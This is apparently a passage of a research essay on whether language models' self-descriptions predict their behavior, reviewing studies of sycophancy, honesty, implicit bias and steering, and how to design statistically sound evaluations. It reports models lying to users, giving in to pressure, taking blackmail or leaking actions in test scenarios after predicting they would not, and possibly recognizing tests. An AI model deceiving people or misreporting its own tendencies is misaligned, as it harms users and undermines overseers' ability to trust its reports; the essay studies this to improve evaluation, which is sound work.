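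The correlation for honesty held up much better, but a few models account for most of it. In separate conversations, it was .86 or higher for three models and .15 or lower for seven.

### How a questionnaire becomes an instruction

A language model generates each reply from the conversation so far. If it has just given a 7 to a statement about intending to seek gains in the card game, it generates its first move from text that includes the statement and the 7. The questionnaire can therefore affect the behavior it is supposed to predict.

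Kocielnik and colleagues also reported how the models behaved on average after each kind of questionnaire, and the differences are large.

| Earlier in the conversation | Cards flipped, out of 32 | Share of dilemmas on which the model gave in |
|---|---|---|
| No questionnaire | 8.9 | 55% |
| Big Five | 13.2 | 17% |
| Questions about avoiding losses or judging independently | 8.1 | 0% |
| Questions about seeking gains or deferring to the user | 18.9 | 43% |

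The models gave in to the user more than half the time without a questionnaire, but almost never after answering questions about independent judgment. A developer who tested a model only after giving it the questionnaire would conclude that it was hardly sycophantic, even though users would talk to it without the questionnaire.

The models gave in less often after questions about deferring (43%) than after no questions, so they weren't simply following the strategy in the questions. Even answering a Big Five questionnaire, which doesn't mention users or dilemmas, reduced the figure to 17%. Answering questions about itself seems to change what a model does next in ways that are hard to predict from the questions.

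This kind of influence can produce a correlation even if the model has no lasting disposition. Suppose a model answered questions about the card game at random, then played in line with its answers. Its answers would predict its play very well in the same conversation and not at all in a new one.

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) showed that an answer can have such an effect even when the model did not choose it. He inserted a "yes" or a "no" as the model's own reply to a question such as whether chess is a sport, then asked a different question about chess. Changing that one word shifted the next answer in all 22 models he studied, although the conversation contained no request for consistency. He also found a pattern of internal activity in each model whose removal left at most 17% of the shift.

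Armstrong's second questions were also yes-or-no, so his experiment doesn't show how much of the .40 comes from this kind of influence. Researchers could find out by replacing some of a model's questionnaire answers with their opposites before the task begins. If the model then acted in line with the replacements, the correlation would be weak evidence of how it usually behaves.

People can also feel bound by an answer they have just given. Schwartz reduced this risk by waiting months before asking students to volunteer. With a language model, starting a new conversation completely removes the earlier answer's influence and is closer to normal use.

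### Does giving the model a character help?

Perhaps the correlations disappeared in separate conversations because nothing linked the two. To give each model a more definite identity, Kocielnik and colleagues had it play 30 characters, including a former Olympic discus thrower and a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians. They put each character's description at the start of both the questionnaire conversation and the task conversation.

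The characters made the questionnaire answers more repeatable. The correlation between a model's openness scores in two conversations rose from .01 to .61, and the same correlation for its stated intentions rose from .53 to .67. But the answers did not predict behavior better. Without the characters, nine of the eleven models had no clearly positive correlation between answers and behavior across conversations, and none of the nine gained one with them. The correlations of the other two models fell. For honesty, the average correlation dropped from .53 to .38.

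Most of these characters had little to do with the tasks. A character who once threw the discus has little reason to flip more cards, so a model could play the part faithfully and still make its usual choices. Han and colleagues had used more relevant characters. When they told models to be agreeable, the models described themselves as much more agreeable but gave in to users only slightly more often, if at all. Telling models to show self-control also changed their questionnaire answers but had no reliable effect on their gambling.

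### What counts as a case?

Studies of people's attitudes and behavior usually compute a correlation across different people. Kocielnik and colleagues computed a separate correlation for each model, across runs of that model under different settings.

The researchers used 27 settings, which combined three temperatures, three seeds and three system prompts. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words, and a seed is a number that starts the random choices. Of the system prompts, which are general instructions that precede a conversation, one was blank, one told the model it was a helpful assistant, and one told it to respond to instructions. With two strategies for each task, this gives 54 cases. The closest human equivalent would be to question and test one person 54 times, in slightly different moods, with half the questionnaires about each strategy.

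A correlation across such cases can be high for a reason unrelated to differences between individuals. Suppose a model rates its intention to judge independently at about 6 and does so on every dilemma, but rates its intention to defer at about 3 and defers on 43% of them. The 54 cases then form two clusters on a graph. If ratings vary by half a point and behavior by ten percentage points within each cluster, the overall correlation is about .90, even if ratings and behavior are unrelated within each cluster.

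Kocielnik and colleagues found such clusters for sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. In these tasks, the correlation mostly depends on whether a model's behavior more closely followed the strategy it rated more highly. It tends to be strongly positive if so and negative if not. For honesty, the correlations ranged from .97 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −.73 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In research on people, an average of .40 usually means that most studies found a moderate relation. Here it combines models whose answers predicted their behavior almost perfectly with models whose answers predicted the opposite of what they did.

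The clusters also mean that 54 cases provide much less evidence than 54 people would. The published margin of error for the average of .40 is very narrow, from .37 to .43, because the calculation treats every run as independent. When the researchers accounted for the similarity between runs of the same model in a second analysis, the estimate for intentions and sycophancy was .53, with a margin from .09 to .98.

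They also compared pairs of runs with the same settings but different strategies, to see whether larger differences in the ratings went with larger differences in behavior. The two were related for the card game (.46) but not for sycophancy (−.02). In the card game, the relation also appeared among runs with the same strategy. The card game has the weakest of the three positive correlations in the first table but provides the best evidence that small differences in a model's answers can go with small differences in its behavior. This evidence also comes from shared conversations, so the answers may have influenced the play.

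A hospital can't use any of these correlations to predict which of two models will be less sycophantic. That requires comparing models with one another, as *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) does. With 11 models, a correlation has to reach about .60 to be significant. Models with higher average neuroticism scores flipped significantly fewer cards, as one would expect, since neurotic people worry more. Models with higher openness scores showed significantly more implicit bias, the opposite of what one would expect. These were the only 2 significant results among 8 combinations of trait and task, so they are weak evidence, but the Big Five may be more useful for comparing models than for comparing runs of one model.

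### Was it the specific wording?

The matched questions did better than the Big Five, but compatibility may not explain why, because the two questionnaires differ in several ways besides how specific they are.

Most importantly, the researchers asked the matched questions about two different strategies, while the Big Five questions didn't refer to any strategy. Switching strategies deliberately added a large source of variation to the matched answers. A model's Big Five scores could vary only with the temperature, the seed and the system prompt, which had hardly any repeatable effect. When the researchers gave the Big Five again in a new conversation with the same settings, the two sets of scores correlated at .01 to .10, depending on the trait, compared with .33 to .62 for the matched questions.

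A measure this unreliable can't predict much, however well it matches the behavior. Suppose neuroticism, measured with a reliability of .10, truly correlated .20 with caution in the card game, and the game measured caution perfectly. By the attenuation formula, the observed correlation would be .20 × √.10, or .06, which is about as high as any of the Big Five results.

Kocielnik and colleagues argue that noise was not the problem, because answers to different statements about the same trait mostly agreed. But this agreement shows only that the statements measured something in common on one occasion, and whatever the answers had in common was mostly gone by the next. The study by Han and colleagues may have the same weakness, because it also related traits to behavior across repeated runs of each model. If the differences between runs were mostly noise, about half of the relations would be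 in the expected direction by chance.

The two questionnaires also differ in tone. The matched one has the model say that it intends to follow a strategy and is committed to it, whereas the Big Five asks only for a description. A statement of commitment is more like an instruction, so it may have had more influence on the task that followed. The scoring also differed, because the researchers compared matched answers with how closely the model followed a strategy, and Big Five answers with what it did, such as the number of cards it flipped. They acknowledge that the comparison is uneven and say they meant to test specificity.

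A fairer test would vary specificity and commitment separately. For example, "I am usually cautious in card games like this one" is fairly specific but commits the model to nothing, while "I intend to be a careful person" is general but expresses a commitment. If compatibility is what matters, the first should predict the model's play better, even in a separate conversation.

### The task that went the other way

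The questions about implicit bias were as specific as the others, but their correlation with behavior was strongly negative. Including this task lowers the average correlation in shared conversations from .40 to .25.

Kocielnik and colleagues treated the implicit bias task differently because the theory of planned behavior covers actions under deliberate control, and tests of implicit bias are meant to get around such control. They included the task partly to check that the theory would not seem to work where it shouldn't. On that reasoning, the correlation should be near zero, but it was negative. They interpret this as a sign that models, like some people, show more bias when they try to suppress it, and they count the result as a success for the theory.

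The scoring may explain the negative correlation more simply. The models sorted the words in nearly the same stereotyped way whatever came before. A model might rate unbiased sorting above quick, intuitive sorting, as its developers would presumably want, and then produce the same stereotypes after both questionnaires. Its behavior would then always fit the lower-rated strategy better, making the correlation negative without any effort to suppress bias. When the researchers instead compared matched runs using the raw bias scores, the relation was weak (.16).

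A questionnaire that matches the behavior well in the four elements would still mislead a developer who relied on it if the model cannot carry out the intentions stated in its answers, or if training has changed its answers about bias more than the associations it learned from text.

### Newer models and better-matched questions

The 11 models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, which much more capable models have since replaced. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran an independent test with a different design, on models including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They measured how often each model did something under many conditions, then asked it to predict those rates. For example, they measured how often it abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, separately for each academic subject. Their correlations show whether a model correctly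 predicted in which conditions it would do this more often.

They also asked each model the same questions about capable AI agents in general. The table shows averages over nine sets of tests.

| Information given to the model | Prediction about itself | Prediction about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | .04 | .16 |
| The exact test questions | .24 | .28 |

Showing a model the exact questions, which is about as close a match as possible, improved the predictions, but the question about AI agents in general worked just as well. Other models' averaged predictions about themselves fitted a model's behavior better (.35) than its own predictions did, and the other models' average measured behavior fitted it better still (.53). The exact questions therefore seem to help a model work out how AI systems tend to respond, rather than bring out knowledge of its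 own habits.

Asking models about themselves did consistently lower their estimates of harmful behavior. From a description alone, they put their own rates 15 percentage points lower, on average, than those of AI agents in general. In the four sets of tests that allowed a comparison, newer and larger models described themselves about as well as older and smaller ones. Their correlations were .02 higher, with a margin of error from −.12 to .17, so a modest improvement is still possible.

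*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also tested matching within single models. It compared a model's rating of a statement with its behavior in scenarios based on that statement, and found that some of the relations were negative.

### Changing the model from the inside

A researcher can also avoid the influence of an earlier answer by changing the model's internal activity instead of its conversation. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on risk-taking, used steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's calculations while it generates text. The researchers applied the same pattern while a model answered questionnaires and, separately, while it played two gambling games. If one disposition shaped both the answers and the play, the pattern should have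 changed both.

They tried patterns from several sources on four fairly small models. Patterns based on descriptions of risk-taking people or broad personality profiles clearly changed questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests and gambling in none of 40. Patterns based on the models' own choices in a game clearly changed gambling in all 16 tests but had only weak and inconsistent effects on the answers. Only about 7% of the effect on gambling carried over from one game to the other.

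Only patterns based on instructions for a particular game often changed both. This seems to support compatibility, but those instructions included phrases such as "Flip as many cards as possible," so the patterns might just have made the models choose larger numbers. When the researchers removed the parts of the patterns linked to such cues, only 32% of the effect on gambling remained. That figure may be too low, because players take risks in these games by choosing larger numbers, so removing the preference for large numbers may also remove part of the disposition to take risks.

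## How should a model's general value statement be tested against its behavior?

Suppose a language model tells someone "I value honesty." In another conversation, working as a hotel's booking assistant, it tells a guest that no rooms are left, although it has just looked up three empty ones. This lie alone doesn't show that the statement was false, since people who value honesty also lie sometimes. "I value honesty" names a target but no action, context or time, so it should be tested against a record of many honest and dishonest acts, and one conversation is a tiny part of that record.

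How much the hotel conversation counts as evidence depends partly on how someone found it. If a tester opened one conversation at random, a model that deceives in 20% of conversations would be 20 times as likely to have deceived in it as a model that deceives in 1%. But users who searched 1,000 conversations for a lie to post would almost certainly find one at either rate.

The tester also has to rule out an honest mistake. With the MASK honesty benchmark, one of the nine sets of tests that Blandfort and Pawar used, the tester first asks the model a question neutrally to find out what it believes, then pressures it to assert something else. The new answer counts as a lie only if it contradicts the earlier one.

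### Three things the statement could mean

"I value honesty" is too vague to test until someone turns it into a claim about behavior. The claim could be that the model tends to be honest, that it never lies, or that it is honest in one specific case.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed | What the hotel conversation shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tendency | "I am usually honest with users." | The rate of deception across many different situations | Very little |
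| Never | "I never deceive users." | A deliberate search for exceptions | The claim is false |
| Named case | "If a hotel tells me to hide empty rooms, I will refuse." | Many runs of that case | A good deal if the hotel gave that instruction, and almost nothing otherwise |

A claim about how a model usually behaves can be tested only if it includes a rate. For example, a model that deceives in 10% of conversations is "usually honest" in the ordinary sense, but a bank would not want it answering customers.

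A single counterexample refutes a model's claim that it never does something, but a clean record can't prove the claim because it only limits how common exceptions can be. Blandfort and Pawar put Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 through 24 situations that tempted them to blackmail someone, leak secrets or let a person die. Neither model did any of these things in 20 runs of each situation. If each model's 480 runs were independent, its true rate could plausibly be no higher than about 0.6%. But because the runs covered only 24 situations, the models might still do these things in up to about 12% of similar situations. Blandfort and Pawar add that their methods cannot detect whether a model recognized it was being tested.

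To test a specific case, the tester should run it many times, changing details that should not matter, such as the guest's name or the date. If the model lies in about half of 100 runs, the tester knows how often it lies in that case to within about ten percentage points. The tester has still learned almost nothing about whether the model would hide a surgeon's complication rate.

Most statements in questionnaires for language models describe tendencies. Juan Manuel Contreras, who wrote 240 agree-or-disagree statements for *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, avoided words like "always" and "never" because every model gives the same answer to statements that contain them. Results from such questionnaires are therefore little help in judging whether a model that claims never to do something is right.

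### A ranking is not a rate

A correlation across models, like most correlations in research on people, shows whether models that rate themselves higher also behave better, but not how often any one model deceives.

Suppose three models rate their own honesty at 5, 6 and 7 out of 7, and deceive users in 30%, 20% and 10% of runs. The ratings predict the models' ranking perfectly, yet the model that rated itself 7 still deceives users in 10% of runs. Now suppose all three rate themselves at 7 and deceive users in one run in 1,000. Their ratings are very accurate, but the correlation is undefined because neither measure varies, as with LaPiere's hotels. Blandfort and Pawar had to leave Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 out of their correlations for the blackmail tests for this reason, even though a perfect record is what a developer would most want.

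Different errors also matter for the two questions. In generalizability theory, a branch of statistics that studies how far a score carries over to other conditions, relative error changes the order of the things being scored, while absolute error also includes anything that shifts all the scores together. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies this distinction to language models that grade written answers, and it applies equally well to tests of honesty. If a tester happens to choose unusually tempting scenarios that raise every model's rate of deception by 15 percentage points, the models will still be ranked correctly, but their rates will all be too high.

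Another question is how one model's behavior varies across situations, such as whether it lies more readily about prices or about safety. Blandfort and Pawar's correlations address this question. A model's predictions could correlate perfectly with its behavior across situations and still underestimate every rate by half.

### Twenty-five models and their reputations

Contreras compared models with one another, using behavior pooled over many conversations. He wrote statements about things chatbots do, such as adding unrequested disclaimers, so a weak result would be harder to blame on a questionnaire designed for people. He gave the statements 30 times each to 25 models from 17 developers, in a new conversation each time. From the answers he identified five traits on which models describe themselves differently, and kept the 100 statements that measured them best.

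The behavioral data came from each model answering 20 everyday requests five times, for a total of 2,500 responses. Contreras had 151 people rate 300 of them, with a median of 37 ratings per model. By the attenuation formula, noise in the ratings limits how strongly they can correlate with self-description. The third column below gives the limits calculated from the published reliabilities.

| Trait | Reliability of people's ratings | Highest correlation possible | Correlation found |
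|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness: adapts to the user, engages | .47 | .68 | .18 |
| Deference: follows instructions, withholds judgment | .31 | .55 | −.10 |
| Guardedness: cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | .62 | .78 | −.14 |
| Boldness: original, opinionated | .50 | .70 | .10 |
| Verbosity: preambles, disclaimers, extra offers | .31 | .56 | .40 |

The average correlation was .09, with a margin of error from −.07 to .18. The five separate correlations are much less precise, since a correlation across 25 models can easily be off by .35 or more.

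Guardedness is the most telling case because people agreed most in their ratings of it, yet the models' self-descriptions did not track those ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity is the exception, with a correlation of .40 between self-descriptions and people's ratings. That is most of the correlation possible with ratings this noisy, but the models' self-descriptions hardly predicted how many words they wrote (.12).

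Pooling far more ratings would still leave the typical relation weak, because the five correlations average about .15 after correction for noise in both measures. That correction may be too small. Contreras estimated reliability by splitting each model's ratings at random, and both halves often included ratings of the same responses, so the estimate mostly reflects disagreement between raters. The models might also have ranked differently on another 20 requests. But even if the true reliabilities were only half as high, the corrected average would be about .21.

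None of the five traits is honesty, so these results do not show directly how well "I value honesty" would do.

### From a statement to the advice it implies

Amir Taubenfeld, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues, in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, tied the behavior more closely to the statements. They began with psychological questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and reworded each usable statement as a claim about the advice a model gives. For example, they turned "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" into a recommendation that people who are upset with someone try to put themselves in that person's shoes.

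They then turned each of the 155 statements into 16 short requests for advice, each with one course of action that fit the statement and one that went against it. In one request, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and has not checked their savings or work schedule. People removed the faulty requests, leaving 2,262. Each of 25 models answered every request 20 times, and another model recorded which action each answer recommended.

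The principle of compatibility predicts a strong relation between a general statement and an index of many behaviors derived from that statement. Taubenfeld and colleagues plot this comparison without giving a single correlation, but their plots show no strong relation. Models' self-ratings often failed to predict how the models ranked on a trait, and did not reliably predict which statements a single model followed more.

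In their most striking finding, all 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it seems, because the midpoint of a rating scale doesn't correspond to a fixed percentage of requests. How often a model recommends the impulsive action depends on how tempting the researchers made it, and human raters preferred it in about 42% of their judgments across the full set of requests. For the comparison with self-ratings, the researchers used only requests on which fewer than 70% of the raters agreed, so that models could not score well just by knowing the obvious answer.

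The models also had to recommend exactly one action in at most two sentences. Without that instruction they often hedged, so the results describe what models advise when a user insists on an answer.

### Asking which situation is worse

Blandfort and Pawar also pooled behavior across many runs to get each rate they asked a model to predict, and they excluded cases where the rates were too noisy to rank. Even so, direct predictions from a description correlated with behavior at only .04.

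One reason is that many models denied they would ever show the behavior. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would abandon a correct answer under pressure 0% of the time in every academic subject, so its predictions could not be used to rank the subjects. Blandfort and Pawar therefore also described two situations at a time and asked the model which one would make the behavior more likely. A model can answer that question without admitting to a particular rate. With these comparisons, the average correlation rose to .22.

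The MASK tests of lying under pressure come closest to testing the statement "I value honesty." On these tests, models' direct predictions correlated with their behavior at .08 and their paired comparisons at .35. These figures are rough because each averages per-model correlations over only nine kinds of situation. Other models' average rate of lying predicted a model's pattern much better (.73). A developer who wants to learn where a model is likely to lie would do better to test similar models than to ask the model itself.

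A correlation of .22 corresponds to about 5% shared variance. Blandfort and Pawar advise developers not to be reassured when a model says "I would not." In the blackmail tests, some models were given the full scenario and every email, predicted that they would take the harmful action at a rate near 0%, and then took it in some runs.

### Why pooling has not closed the gap

In the studies of people's religious, dominant and environmental behavior, adding more acts would have raised the correlation toward a limit of about .7. The three studies of models pooled behavior and found mostly weak relations, which suggests that the limit is low for many of the self-descriptions they tested.

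Contreras's possible explanation is that the later stages of training teach a model how to describe itself as a helpful assistant without making its behavior match. If so, sampling a thousand more conversations would measure the behavior more precisely but make the self-description no more informative.

There are exceptions. In an experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), models were asked to send a small amount of bitcoin to various recipients. On average, they tried more times when they had rated the recipient more highly. Each rating was the average of 50 answers about a donation to that recipient, so the measures were both pooled and well matched.

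The measured relation also depends on whether models can decline to answer. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared the stated preferences of 24 models with their choices in dilemmas. The two agreed much better when models could decline to state a preference, which removed answers that meant little. When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, so many did that the correlation fell to zero or below. A weak correlation may therefore arise partly because a model has no settled preference on some questions.

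A developer has to measure a particular kind of behavior directly until someone shows that a particular value statement predicts it. The statement is still useful for deciding what to measure.

### How to spend a thousand runs

Suppose a developer can do 1,000 runs to estimate how often a model deceives users, and the true rate is 10%. The developer could run ten scenarios 100 times each, or 200 scenarios five times each. Using 200 scenarios makes the estimate about four times as precise.

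To see why, suppose each run is scored 1 if the model deceives and 0 if it does not. If the model deceives in 10% of runs, the variance of this score is .10 × .90 = .09. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits this kind of variance into a part from differences between scenarios, since some elicit deception more often than others, and a part from the model's inconsistency within a scenario. Suppose the differences between scenarios account for .04 and the inconsistency within them for .05.

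A simple model with these figures deceives half the time in tempting scenarios, which make up one in five, and never in the rest. Its overall rate is .2 × .5 = .10. The variance between scenarios is .2 × (.5 − .1)² + .8 × (0 − .1)² = .04. The variance within each tempting scenario is .5 × .5 = .25, and within the others it is zero, so the average variance within scenarios is .2 × .25 = .05.

Now let n be the number of scenarios and k the number of runs of each. Averaging k runs of one scenario divides the inconsistency by k but does nothing about which scenario it is, so the average for one scenario has a variance of .04 + .05/k. Averaging over n scenarios chosen at random divides all of that by n:

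variance of the estimate = .04/n + .05/(nk)

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate.

| Design | Variance from scenarios | Variance from runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 scenarios, 100 runs each | .00400 | .00005 | .064 |
| 50 scenarios, 20 runs each | .00080 | .00005 | .029 |
| 200 scenarios, 5 runs each | .00020 | .00005 | .016 |
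| 1,000 scenarios, 1 run each | .00004 | .00005 | .009 |

Every row has a total of 1,000 runs, so the variance from runs is the same and only the number of scenarios changes the standard error. With 200 scenarios, the developer will usually get an estimate between 7% and 13%. With ten, the estimate could easily be 0% or 20%. There is an 11% chance that none of the ten scenarios is tempting, in which case the developer will see 1,000 honest runs and conclude that the model does not deceive. Running the same ten scenarios a million times each would lower the standard error only from .064 to .063.

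The mistake is easy to miss, because a developer who treats the 1,000 runs as independent will calculate a standard error of .009 whatever the design. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a correction by the survey statistician Leslie Kish that multiplies the variance of the mean by 1 + ρ(k − 1), where k is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between scenarios. Here ρ is .04/.09, or .44, so with 100 runs per scenario the variance of the mean is 45 times as large. The 1,000 runs therefore give an estimate about as precise as 22 independent runs would.

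Real models may be even more consistent within a scenario than this invented one. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that even on requests for advice that evenly split human raters, a model recommended the same action in over 90% of its runs, on average. Most of the uncertainty about such a model's general tendency comes from the choice of requests.

One run in each of 1,000 scenarios is the most precise design in the table, but someone has to write and check 1,000 scenarios. If adding a scenario takes as much work as c runs, the best number of runs per scenario is √(c × .05/.04), which is five when c is 20.

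Running each problem several times also shows whether a model gives inconsistent results on the same problem or does better on some problems than on others, which a single run of each cannot distinguish. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes two sets of reasoning problems on which language models averaged about 83%. On the set involving small tables of data, models were fairly consistent on each problem but did much better on some problems than on others. On the set involving logical fallacies, scores varied less between problems, but models were less consistent on each one.

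### When repeating a few scenarios is right

Testing ten scenarios is a poor way to estimate a general tendency, but it works well if the developer cares only about those ten. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider set of similar questions. For the fixed set, the choice of scenarios adds no error, so 1,000 runs give a standard error of √(.05/1,000), or .007.

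Running a few scenarios many times is also a bad way to test a claim that a model never does something. Suppose a model deceives half the time in one of every 100 scenarios and never in the others. The chance of seeing even one deception is about 10% with ten scenarios run 100 times each, and about 86% with 200 scenarios run five times each.

The formula assumes that the scenarios are independent. If a developer writes ten stories and makes 20 versions of each by changing the names, the 200 scenarios may provide little more information than ten would. Miller found that accounting for related questions made the standard error on one reading test about three times as large.

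Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make a model give nearly the same answer every time, because this changes the behavior under test. A model that deceives in 40% of runs of a scenario at its normal temperature might never do so at the lowest one.

### The choices in order

The developer should define the claim before writing any scenarios. "The model values honesty" could become "When the truth would cost the company a sale, the model deceives the customer in fewer than 2% of conversations." This version specifies an action, a target, a context and a limit. Setting the limit in advance prevents the developer from deciding, after seeing the results, that 6% is close enough.

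The scenarios should then fit that claim. If it concerns sales conversations, the developer can list the products, the kinds of customer and the reasons to lie, and draw scenarios from the whole list, not just the most dramatic cases. People who do not know the results should check that each scenario tests the claim. Taubenfeld and colleagues' checkers rejected 8% of the advice requests. When the researchers secretly paired 100 requests with the wrong statements, the checkers rejected 87% of them, which shows they were paying attention.

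The developer should ask about the model's values and observe its behavior in separate conversations, because Kocielnik and colleagues found that answering a questionnaire can change what a model does next. The developer should also ask in more than one way. Contreras included 60 questions in which a model chose between four responses to a situation, and the models' ranking on these questions was unrelated to their ranking on the agree-or-disagree statements (r = −.07). Asking the model the same question about AI agents in general shows whether its answer about itself contains anything specific to it.

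The developer should report the reliability of the results as well as their average, especially when comparing models. Suppose the true rates of different models have a standard deviation of five percentage points, and half of the .04 variance between scenarios comes from effects that are the same for every model. If all the models face the same scenarios, that half does not affect their ranking. With ten scenarios and 100 runs each, the reliability of the differences between models is about .55, so even a perfect self-description could correlate with the measured rates at only about .74. With 200 scenarios and five runs each, the reliability is about .94.

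Testing more scenarios doesn't make up for having few models, though. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of .40 would take about 50 models. According to *GYROval*, with 11 to 20 models the usual significance tests produce false alarms 8% to 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

The developer should also report whether people or language models rated the behavior. In Contreras's study, models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at .53 with ratings by other language models, but at only .18 with ratings by people. A developer who used only the automated ratings would have thought the self-descriptions were fairly accurate.

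Finally, a report of the results should list serious individual acts beside the average, with the number of chances the model had to commit each one. Suppose the model deceived customers in 1.5% of 1,000 runs, mostly by exaggerating how quickly a product was selling out. Suppose also that in 40 runs where a safety recall was relevant, it twice hid the recall from a parent buying a car seat. The average is within the 2% limit, but a 5% rate of hiding recalls could be reason enough not to release the model.
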